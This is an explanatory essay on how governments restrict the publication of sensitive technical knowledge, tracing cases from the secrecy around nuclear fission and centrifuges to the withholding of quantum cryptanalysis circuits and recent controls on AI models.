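# How governments treat the open publication of strategically sensitive technical knowledge, from nuclear physics to AI

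## What can a government do to stop or slow the publication of technical knowledge?

Governments use laws, contracts and sometimes simple requests to keep technical knowledge out of general circulation. They have done so with nuclear physics, cryptography, pathogen research and software flaws, and more recently with artificial intelligence. Publication here means making information available to anyone who wants it, with no limit on passing it on, so it does not include a sale to one customer or a theft by one spy. Most of the disputed knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian purposes and military or harmful ones, so a ban that hampers an attacker usually also hampers someone with a good reason to know.

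In 2025 Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, found a way for a future attack on elliptic-curve cryptography to use about a tenth of the computing resources. This kind of encryption protects cryptocurrencies and many other systems. A large enough quantum computer could break it, but nobody has built one yet. Gidney had published similar improvements before, but the plan to publish this one met pushback, as Gidney recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026).

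People who maintain encrypted systems need to know what resources an attack would require so they can decide how soon to switch to encryption that resists quantum computers. But Gidney thought it possible, though not likely, that a quantum computer capable of such an attack would exist within years. If it did, some companies, especially hardware makers, would not finish switching in time, and the details of the attack might help attackers more than defenders.

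In March 2026, Google compromised by publishing its estimate of the resources needed for a quantum attack on cryptocurrency while withholding the circuits, the sequences of operations that the quantum computer would carry out. It included a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders verify a claim without seeing what lies behind it. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimates that the attack would take a few minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer. That is about a twentieth of the qubits in earlier estimates. Two months later, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the Inria centre in Rennes, published circuits with similar requirements. Schrottenloher had read the Google team's earlier papers, one of which explained how to use fewer qubits in the most demanding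 step of the attack.

Google consulted the US government before publishing, and neither account mentions an order to withhold anything. An administration that wanted to go beyond consultation would have considered the following tools.

### The American tools

| Tool | Whom it binds | When it acts | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Officials, contractors and grant holders who handle government information | Before the work, or at any point before release | An authorised official expects disclosure to damage national security |
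| Secrecy by statute | Anyone, on the government's reading | As soon as the information exists | The subject: nuclear weapons, special nuclear material and its use in producing energy |
| Secrecy order | Patent applicants | After filing, before the patent office publishes | A defence agency judges disclosure harmful to national security |
| Export licence | Anyone sending controlled items or technology to foreign countries or persons | Before the transfer | The item is on a control list |
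| Funding condition | Whoever takes the money | Before the award or before publication | The funder's review finds a risk |
| Criminal law on instructions | Anyone | After the act | Intent, or knowledge of someone else's intent, to commit a crime |
| Request for restraint | Nobody | At any time | Officials or fellow scientists are worried |
| Delayed or limited release | Nobody, unless the parties sign an agreement | At publication | The holder's own judgement, often after official consultation |

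A government can classify information it owns or controls, which means marking it secret and penalizing its disclosure. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the American rules. ISOO, the office that oversees the system, confirms in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that they still applied in August 2026. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or produced or commissioned it, and only if the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Cryptology and scientific matters relating to national security can be classified, but basic research with no clear link to national security cannot. Officials may also classify a collection of individually harmless items if together they reveal something new. Schrottenloher's work was such a collection. The order does not cover a result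 that a company reaches with its own money, however dangerous it is.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 imposes secrecy on information about nuclear weapons and about making and using special nuclear material, even if a private person developed it without federal help. The Act calls this information Restricted Data, and lawyers call it "born classified". Whether the US Constitution permits this is a separate question, given its strong presumption against prior restraint (an official order that stops speech before it happens).

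A narrower law covers inventions. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents shows the defence agencies patent applications that raise security concerns. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner must order the invention kept secret and withhold the patent. If the government already has a property interest in the invention, possible harm is enough. An order lasts a year and the agency can have it renewed annually, but in wartime it runs until a year after hostilities end. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and ask for compensation. An applicant who publishes anyway can lose the invention and every claim against the government based on it. The procedure applies only when an inventor files for a patent, so it does not cover a scientist who writes a journal article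 instead.

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Most dual-use items fall under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). "Technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and Security* explains that giving such information to a foreign national inside the United States may count as a "deemed export". A scientist writing in American Scientist's *How Much Free Speech for Scientists?* (2000) thought this rule was vague, and also ineffective because an American in the same room can repeat everything to a foreigner the next day. With some exceptions, the rules also do not cover information that is already public, which limits their use as a check on publication.

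A government can attach conditions to research it funds. It can review a project before making the award, or review the manuscript before it goes to a journal. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* points out that requiring manuscript review may expose the work to export licensing. US export rules exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, only if no government office reviews the results before publication.

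Criminal law punishes the speaker after publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* describes a federal law on teaching or distributing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction. The prosecutor must show that the speaker intended the information to be used for a crime, or gave it to a person knowing that this person planned one. Someone who posts a recipe publicly, without intending a crime or knowing of anyone else's plans, commits neither offence. A Department of Justice committee had already found that anyone could easily get detailed bomb-making instructions from reference books, the underground press and the internet. Police agencies still expected those instructions to help future attackers, despite their wide availability.

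A government can also ask researchers not to publish. Physicists in the United States stopped publishing on nuclear fission before the country entered the Second World War, though no law required it. In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, reportedly asked AI companies to pause research on using AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all complied (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, in The Jerusalem Post), but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026). The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). Informal requests are hard for outsiders to check because there is no published order or appeal to examine.

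Whoever holds a finding can also release it late, or only to some people. In software security, an established practice called coordinated disclosure does both. The finder first tells those who can repair a flaw, then publishes the details after an agreed delay. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 applies a similar idea to AI. Under the order, the federal government asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with it up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited a release much more tightly. In a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted, they said that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had reported them to the government, and would not publish their methods.

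If someone makes a discovery outside nuclear physics with private money, does not want a patent, and intends to publish it openly, few of the measures on the list apply apart from persuasion.

### Openness and restriction

Google's proof had a flaw, which the security firm Trail of Bits described about two weeks after the proof appeared, in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). The firm had exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a proof that beat Google's on every measure, without making any quantum breakthrough. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims stood. But readers who could not see the circuits had only the proof to rely on, and outsiders could find the flaw because Google had made the code public.

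The first argument for openness is that it lets others check for errors. It also helps defenders, who can't plan against an attack without knowing what resources it takes. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Openness speeds up research, since scientists build on what they can read (Schrottenloher slightly lowered one of Google's resource estimates). It lets the public see a danger, take precautions and press companies and officials to fix it. Openness helps with hiring too, and a government that closes off a field may end up with weaker people in it. The *American Scientist* article warned that heavier restrictions would put students off jobs at the national laboratories, and perhaps off science entirely. The National Academies add that even scientists doing secret work need contact with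 outside colleagues, including foreigners.

The basic argument for restricting publication is that it cannot be undone. Officials who delay a harmless paper by mistake can quickly release it, but they cannot recall a dangerous one after it is published. The classification rules account for this by letting an agency reclassify information it has properly released only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.

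Publication may also save an adversary years of work, and the person who publishes seldom suffers the resulting harm. When the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* decided to print a paper on weak points in the milk supply, Stewart Simonson, then a senior US health official, objected that if the academy had misjudged the risk, the health department would have to deal with the consequences. The range of knowledge worth hiding is wider when the adversary is weak. Only advanced knowledge was worth hiding from the Soviet Union, which had excellent scientists of its own, but fairly ordinary knowledge may help a terrorist group that starts with much less.

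The National Academies describe this last argument but do not adopt it. They prefer "high fences" around narrow areas, meaning strict secrecy for a few sharply defined subjects and little or no control over the rest. Long lists of "sensitive" topics leave researchers unsure what is restricted, and in a fast-moving field the government may spend its effort guarding what is freely available elsewhere. This approach seems right but incomplete, because it gives officials no guidance on dangerous results outside the restricted areas, such as Gidney's.

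Gidney has since decided that Google should have published. Announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, and quantum computing is so small a field that wide attention could multiply the number of people working on it a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. A violent attacker can also learn from the announcement whom to coerce. These arguments are stronger against announcing a result while withholding the details than against complete secrecy. If Google had said nothing, Schrottenloher would have had no target, but defenders would have had no warning. The two months are also weak evidence about other fields, because the missing pieces were already in print and a trained person could put them together at a desk.

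### Ideas, recipes, files and materials

How long a secret lasts depends a good deal on what it consists of. An idea is a principle, or just the news that something is possible. A recipe sets out the steps, but whoever follows it still needs equipment and often tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. A working file is much easier to use, because it runs on any suitable machine. A physical material, such as enriched uranium or a vial of virus, cannot be copied as easily as a file, and a government can count and guard it.

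Google's case has all four layers. The idea is that the attack takes a tenth of the resources people thought it did. The recipe is Schrottenloher's paper, the file is the circuits written out in full, and the physical part is a quantum computer with half a million qubits. Nobody can use the file to carry out the attack until someone has that machine, which is a large part of why publishing was defensible at all.

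The layers can also overlap, since controlling stocks of a virus is less effective once a laboratory can build the virus from a written sequence. In 2002, researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had assembled a working poliovirus from made-to-order chemical sequences bought by mail. Eckard Wimmer, who led the work, said it proved that a terrorist could make such an agent without access to a dangerous microbe.

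Files are difficult for a government to deal with because anyone can copy them perfectly for free, and a recipient may need very little understanding to use one, so a file can do harm much as a device does. But programmers also read software and learn from it. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that software conveys ideas and know-how, and that limits on access to AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as the older limits on encryption.

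An AI model is largely a file of this kind. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and together with the model's architecture (the design for combining them) they make up the working system. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whereas a hosted model stays on its developer's servers and customers use it over the internet.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two hosted Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers. About two weeks later the government relented and, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic restored access worldwide. No directive could cut off access to an open-weight model this way, because copies would already be on other people's computers. But hosting the models did not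 remove the government's concern. By Anthropic's account, officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in finding software vulnerabilities. Users could have obtained that help even though the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers.

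## Did keeping nuclear physics secret slow the spread of the bomb?

In a fission bomb, heavy nuclei split and release neutrons, which split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The fuel is usually either uranium enriched in its rare isotope uranium-235 or plutonium, which forms inside nuclear reactors. Both are hard to make, so a government that wants a bomb needs a design and must also learn how to produce the fuel.

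In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records. Today there are nine. Secrecy may be one reason the number has stayed so low, and scientists tried it before any government did.

### The moratorium of 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought, correctly at the time, that his proposed reaction would not work, and they found scientific secrecy alien. In *Scientists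 with a secret* (1976), Weart uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. Nobody yet knew whether a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

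On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was probably also studying whether fission releases neutrons. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if it did. But the letter was tentative. Szilard told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything, and weeks passed without one. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

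The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to hold them. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more practical plan. Authors would submit papers as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan. Niels Bohr accepted it, though he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that anyone could keep the secret.

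Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his group could not imagine everyone sticking to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also needed money to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb, and they might not get that money if someone else published first. Joliot's group also believed the secret was already out, because an American news service had confused a harmless observation by a Washington laboratory with the discovery the French had just made. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, blamed a letter in the *Physical Review* instead.

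On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Columbia released its papers too.

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States and the Soviet Union continued. Szilard asked the US government to step in, and he proposed paying young physicists who gave up publishing papers that would have established their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

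In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed the papers around by post, cleared the harmless ones, and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks he had shut down open publication of sensitive American fission research without any law or official order. It helped that nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, and that France was collapsing as he wrote.

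The effort to keep this research secret almost came too late. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made the first element heavier than uranium but had not noticed its connection with fission. A few weeks earlier, Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting the next element, now called plutonium.

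### Graphite and the missing papers

If the moratorium changed the course of the war, it probably did so through graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, reconsidered and asked Fermi to keep it secret.

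Later that year German physicists made their own measurement and got it wrong. They gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which contains a rare isotope of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks the American figure could have led them to take a different approach. Secrecy also kept the figure from the British, who were future allies. It could have helped them too, since they had followed French refugees in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

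Historians disagree about how much this mattered. German officials had other evidence on graphite from the physicist Wilhelm Hanle, who argued that impurities explained the bad result. The army still preferred heavy water because it thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. An American paper would have strengthened Hanle's case without making graphite cheaper.

Germany was also probably never close to a bomb. Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, that the Germans decided against a full-scale project at about the time President Roosevelt gave initial approval for one, in October 1941. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of research on Szilard by an AI safety institute, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may have made little difference, because it fell far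 behind for other reasons. That seems right about the outcome, but it doesn't make the decision a bad one, since nobody in New York in 1940 knew how the German work would turn out, and withholding one number did little harm.

Secrecy also alerted the Soviet Union to the bomb projects. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American and British papers on fission had stopped appearing. He correctly concluded that both countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Bellovin, in *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), suggests that this was arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to go ahead. That may be too strong, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the British project since 1941. Still, Flerov needed only a library to reach his conclusion, because Breit's committee could withhold results but couldn't hide the sudden lack of papers.

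### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, calls the history one of the great documents of the nuclear age and describes its delicate balance between openness and secrecy.

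In *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, von Hippel quotes the preface in which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, explained the report's purpose. Groves wrote that the government was releasing all the relevant science it could "without violating the needs of national security", and he warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more faced severe penalties. The public could now see what it had paid for, and scientists leaving the project knew what they were allowed to discuss.

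Smyth wrote mostly about physics. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* points out that he largely left out the chemistry, engineering and metallurgy, which were the harder part. Von Hippel reasonably objects to the word "misinformation", since Smyth omitted things but didn't falsify them. He left out most of the work on the plutonium bomb, and Dennis counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the project's real secrets. Smyth recalled in an article for the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, that the book was supposed to be called *Atomic Bombs*, but the first copies were printed without the title for secrecy. Someone was supposed to add it with a rubber stamp at the last minute but never did.

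Soviet scientists quickly had a Russian translation of the report, and its editors compared two American editions closely enough to spot small differences. The report gave them a trustworthy outline of how the Americans had built the bomb. Spies gave them far more, including detailed design information from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Even with those documents, by Dennis's account, the Soviets needed four years to build the industry behind a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. Because they had both the report and the stolen papers, it is hard to say how much time the report alone saved them.

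The Smyth Report's influence is easier to trace in smaller countries. Gunnar Randers, a Norwegian astrophysicist, found in it the names of old acquaintances who had worked on the bomb. In 1946 he toured the United States to question project veterans, then went home to build a reactor. In the Netherlands, Jacob Kistemaker had a copy for only one day and stayed up all night reading it. By 1953 he had enriched a few milligrams of uranium.

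### Opening reactor science, guarding enrichment

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 imposed strict secrecy on nearly all of this work. American, British and Canadian officials met regularly to decide what they could release. By 1948 they accepted that a capable enemy could rediscover any scientific fact, and that keeping the fact secret after that would hurt only the countries doing so and their friends. In February 1950, a few months after the first Soviet test, they agreed to declassify low-power research reactors. France had already finished one, and Norway was building another with Dutch uranium.

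A Yugoslav physicist working at the Norwegian reactor then measured how readily uranium-235 splits at different neutron energies, and published the results in 1954 while the American figures were still secret. Kistemaker believed that European successes like this had forced Washington to relax its secrecy. But the officials' minutes suggest that they mainly wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and saw less point in hiding something from the Dutch once the Soviets could do it.

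A bigger change came with Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology that President Eisenhower announced in December 1953. Congress loosened the law the next year. Governments kept bomb design secret, but in August 1955 they released a great deal of reactor science at a United Nations conference in Geneva, where French scientists described how to extract plutonium from used fuel.

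Some of this openness probably helped later weapons programmes. Dennis thinks India and Israel both applied knowledge from their civilian work. But Israel also needed heavy water for its reactor, which the information shared at Geneva could not provide. The United States insisted on safeguards against military use, which Israel resisted. Israel therefore turned to Norway, and in 1959 the two countries agreed on a sale with much weaker checks. Twenty tons went from Britain to Israel, and British officials decided not to tell the Americans.

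After 1955, governments still tried to keep the gas centrifuge secret. It spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter uranium-235, and the Manhattan Project had dropped it as unreliable. While the Soviets held him after the war, the engineer Gernot Zippe helped solve its main problems. He then brought what he knew to an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how American officials reacted. A study they received in 1960 estimated that a non-industrial country, with outside help, could make enough material for a weapon in about eight years. The plant would use little power, which would make it easier to hide.

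That year the United States asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify new centrifuge work, and they agreed. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the plan would succeed but thought it "worth trying". British experts pointed out that anyone could build an inefficient centrifuge from information already public. The talks then leaked, and newspapers around the world reported what the centrifuge might do.

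Still, only 495 Americans had held a clearance for centrifuge information by late 1966, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. The secrecy failed in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The theft may have slowed Pakistan down. Khan took incomplete plans for a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned, and the plans did not explain why its designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* cites an estimate by Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, that Pakistan's version took six years to complete. Countries that developed a simpler machine themselves took two years on average.

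### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s American analysts were writing about the "Nth country", meaning whichever country got the bomb next. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether such a country could design a bomb from published sources. The National Security Archive has collected the declassified records, though the government blacked out most of their technical content.

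Livermore gave the job to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid secret information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. All three received security clearances anyway, because any weapon design they produced would be secret by law as soon as they created it.

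The laboratory expected the work to take one year, but it took three. In April 1967 Dobson and Selden put their design through a "hypothetical test", and Livermore's experts judged that it would have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. The report had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device, which would have fitted in a truck or aeroplane but was too big for a missile. Dobson and Selden might have finished sooner with the easier of the two wartime bomb types, but they chose the harder one, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a government might care more about quick results.

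The experiment is good evidence that classification no longer protected the basic design, but weaker evidence about what a small country could do. Nobody built or detonated the device. James Frank, the Livermore veteran who edited the designers' report, put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three would have succeeded. They worked at a weapons laboratory with a good technical library, and their report includes a section on possible security leaks there as well as in the open literature. People who had designed real bombs also judged their design, a check that an Nth country would not have had.

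Above all, they did not have to make the plutonium. The report estimated that the facilities for making it would typically cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred.

The government still treats the list of publications they used as secret, even though every item on it was public. This makes some sense, because much of the work lay in finding the right papers among thousands, and a reader with the list could skip that search.

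### Skill that nobody wrote down

Someone who has drawings of a bomb is still far from being able to build one. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that weapons designers rely on tacit knowledge as well as written information. They think that if all design stopped and nobody trained new designers, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. People could make them again, but they would have to rediscover a good deal. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists this loss of skill as one way to make disarmament harder to undo.

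The book version of their argument, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, starts with Los Alamos. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to join because the job would be easy once the fissile material was available. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems nobody had expected.

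Britain is an even better case, since more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the war they wrote down what they remembered and set out to copy the American bomb. They planned for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together, but ended up with more than 5,000. The job took five years, longer than the original, and they had to change the design. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master it. Dennis adds that Livermore's first two tests failed despite its full access to Los Alamos's written knowledge, though its designers were deliberately trying something new.

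MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers, who said that even their best computer models left out important physics. The designers considered a prediction good if the explosion's yield came within 25 per cent of it. Experienced people used their judgement to make up for what the models left out, and Dennis estimates that it takes about ten years to train someone to that level.

This evidence has several problems, most of which the two sociologists raise themselves. The British and the others were producing their own material while they designed their bombs, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. The American designers had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons, and their experience may not apply much to a crude one. They also had a reason to stress experience, because many of them wanted to keep testing. Finally, skills that start out tacit don't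 always remain so. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first it worked only for technicians with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

Iraq tested that last point. By 1991 it had money, trained staff, modern computers and a thorough collection of the open literature, and Western companies had sold it much of the specialised equipment. It still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended the programme. However, it had also chosen a slow way of enriching uranium, so its failure is weak evidence about the importance of skill alone.

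Livermore's result is evidence against the idea that designing a simple bomb requires years of working beside people who have done it before. It doesn't weaken the rest of MacKenzie and Spinardi's case, because most of the British trouble was in manufacturing: casting explosives without flaws, handling plutonium, and finding crucibles that molten metal would not corrode. Dennis seems about right that missing skill makes a programme slower and more expensive but probably won't stop it.

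### Secrecy or control of materials?

Governments stopped trying to keep much of the physics secret and began tracking uranium and plutonium instead. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States would share reactor science with countries that let inspectors check where the nuclear material went. The IAEA began work in 1957, and since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required members without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections.

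Controlling fissile material was a better use of effort than keeping the physics secret. In August 1945 the United States knew more about bombs than anyone, but it had run out of enriched uranium and could not have built a second uranium bomb until January 1946. Nearly every later programme had to spend heavily to obtain fissile material. A country can copy a design without anyone noticing, whereas reactors and enrichment plants are large and need equipment that other governments can watch for. The physics has been largely public since 1955, yet the number of nuclear-armed states has grown slowly. The National Security Archive, which would like to see more of the Livermore records, calls fissile material the most significant barrier and thinks design information still deserves protection.

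Secrecy and material control overlap because the most useful nuclear secrets were about how to make fissile material. The centrifuge agreement of 1960 therefore served both purposes. It probably delayed the spread of the bomb, but it is hard to say by how much, since several countries built centrifuges without stealing anything.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, thinks secrecy can no longer delay the spread of the bomb. His history of centrifuge development covers twenty countries. According to his abstract, posted by the Rising Powers Initiative, nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or goods that export controls could stop. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had done so with minimal technical and human resources, and that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s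 and 1980s. If he is right, the case for material control is weaker, as well as the case for secrecy, because a small centrifuge plant is very hard to detect.

Few of those countries have bombs, and Montgomery argues that this is because many governments never wanted one badly enough. Sweden, Switzerland, Japan, Australia and West Germany explored the idea but went no further. Others wanted a bomb but ran their programmes badly or attracted attention by buying parts abroad. Khan's customers all used similar components, which helped intelligence agencies follow the shipments. For capable states in recent decades, motive probably explains more than secrecy or a shortage of fissile material. In the first twenty years or so, when enrichment required an enormous and expensive plant, the shortage of material was the main obstacle.

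A terrorist group is unlikely to run an enrichment plant, so it would have to steal or buy uranium or plutonium. After the attacks of September 2001, Selden said that such a group could make a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Keeping designs secret might still slow it down, but it could not build a bomb from a design until it had the material.

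## Can a government make a private person's own idea secret?

The law made the Livermore physicists' bomb design secret at once. They worked for the government, but on the government's reading of the law, the design would have been just as secret if they had done the work at home, with their own money and books from a public library.

### Born secret

In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only technical information, but nobody could find a workable line between the two. One witness told the Senate that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada, and Congress decided to control nearly all nuclear information. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the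 American rules, these controls went further than any Congress imposed before or after.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 called the controlled information Restricted Data. It meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish without harming the country's defence and security. The 1954 Act, which replaced it, has much the same three parts:

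- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Congress added the word "design" in 1954. It also made release easier by letting officials declassify anything that posed no "undue risk", whereas the old test had required that release have no adverse effect at all.

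Under the "born secret" reading of the Act, information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists. Unlike ordinary classification, this requires no decision by an official, and officials can only remove information from the category.

On this reading, the Act applies even to ideas that a private person develops independently. It allows people to work out how a bomb functions but forbids them to tell anyone who lacks authorisation. An inventor without a clearance could even lose the right to possess their own results. The definition doesn't require a human author, so it might also cover an AI system's output.

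In practice, officials have been less absolute. They let companies openly research new ways of separating isotopes until a method shows a reasonable chance of producing useful quantities of nuclear material, so this information becomes secret in what the history calls its "adolescence". Since 1998, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such determination, in June 2001, covered parts of SILEX, a process that uses lasers to enrich uranium. On the born secret reading, this decision only recognised a status the information already had.

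Private parties have usually given way when the government asked. In 1950 *Scientific American* was about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Commission asked for cuts. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, and they stopped. Because nobody refused, no court had to decide whether the government could have forced them.

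### The test for stopping a publication

A refusal would have raised the question of prior restraint, which American courts treat with more hostility than punishment after publication. The usual reason, given by Kraemer and Gostin (2012) in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, is that a prior restraint keeps an idea from ever being heard. A publisher threatened with prosecution can still publish, and the public can then judge whether the government was right to object.

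The main exception comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that judges had used to shut a scandal-mongering newspaper. The Court added that the protection had limits, and that nobody would question a government's power in wartime to stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships or the number and location of troops. This was an aside, since the newspaper had printed no such information, but later courts have treated it as the model for a permissible restraint. The harm in the example is easy to see because an enemy who knows the sailing date can sink the ship and kill the soldiers aboard.

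Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court (1971) refused to block publication. Its unsigned opinion repeated that any prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and held that the government had not met its burden of justifying this one.

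The test that lawyers usually quote for blocking publication comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States*. Stewart accepted that the government was right to worry about some of the documents, but he voted to let the newspapers publish because he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Only one other justice, Byron White, joined the opinion, so it never had a majority.

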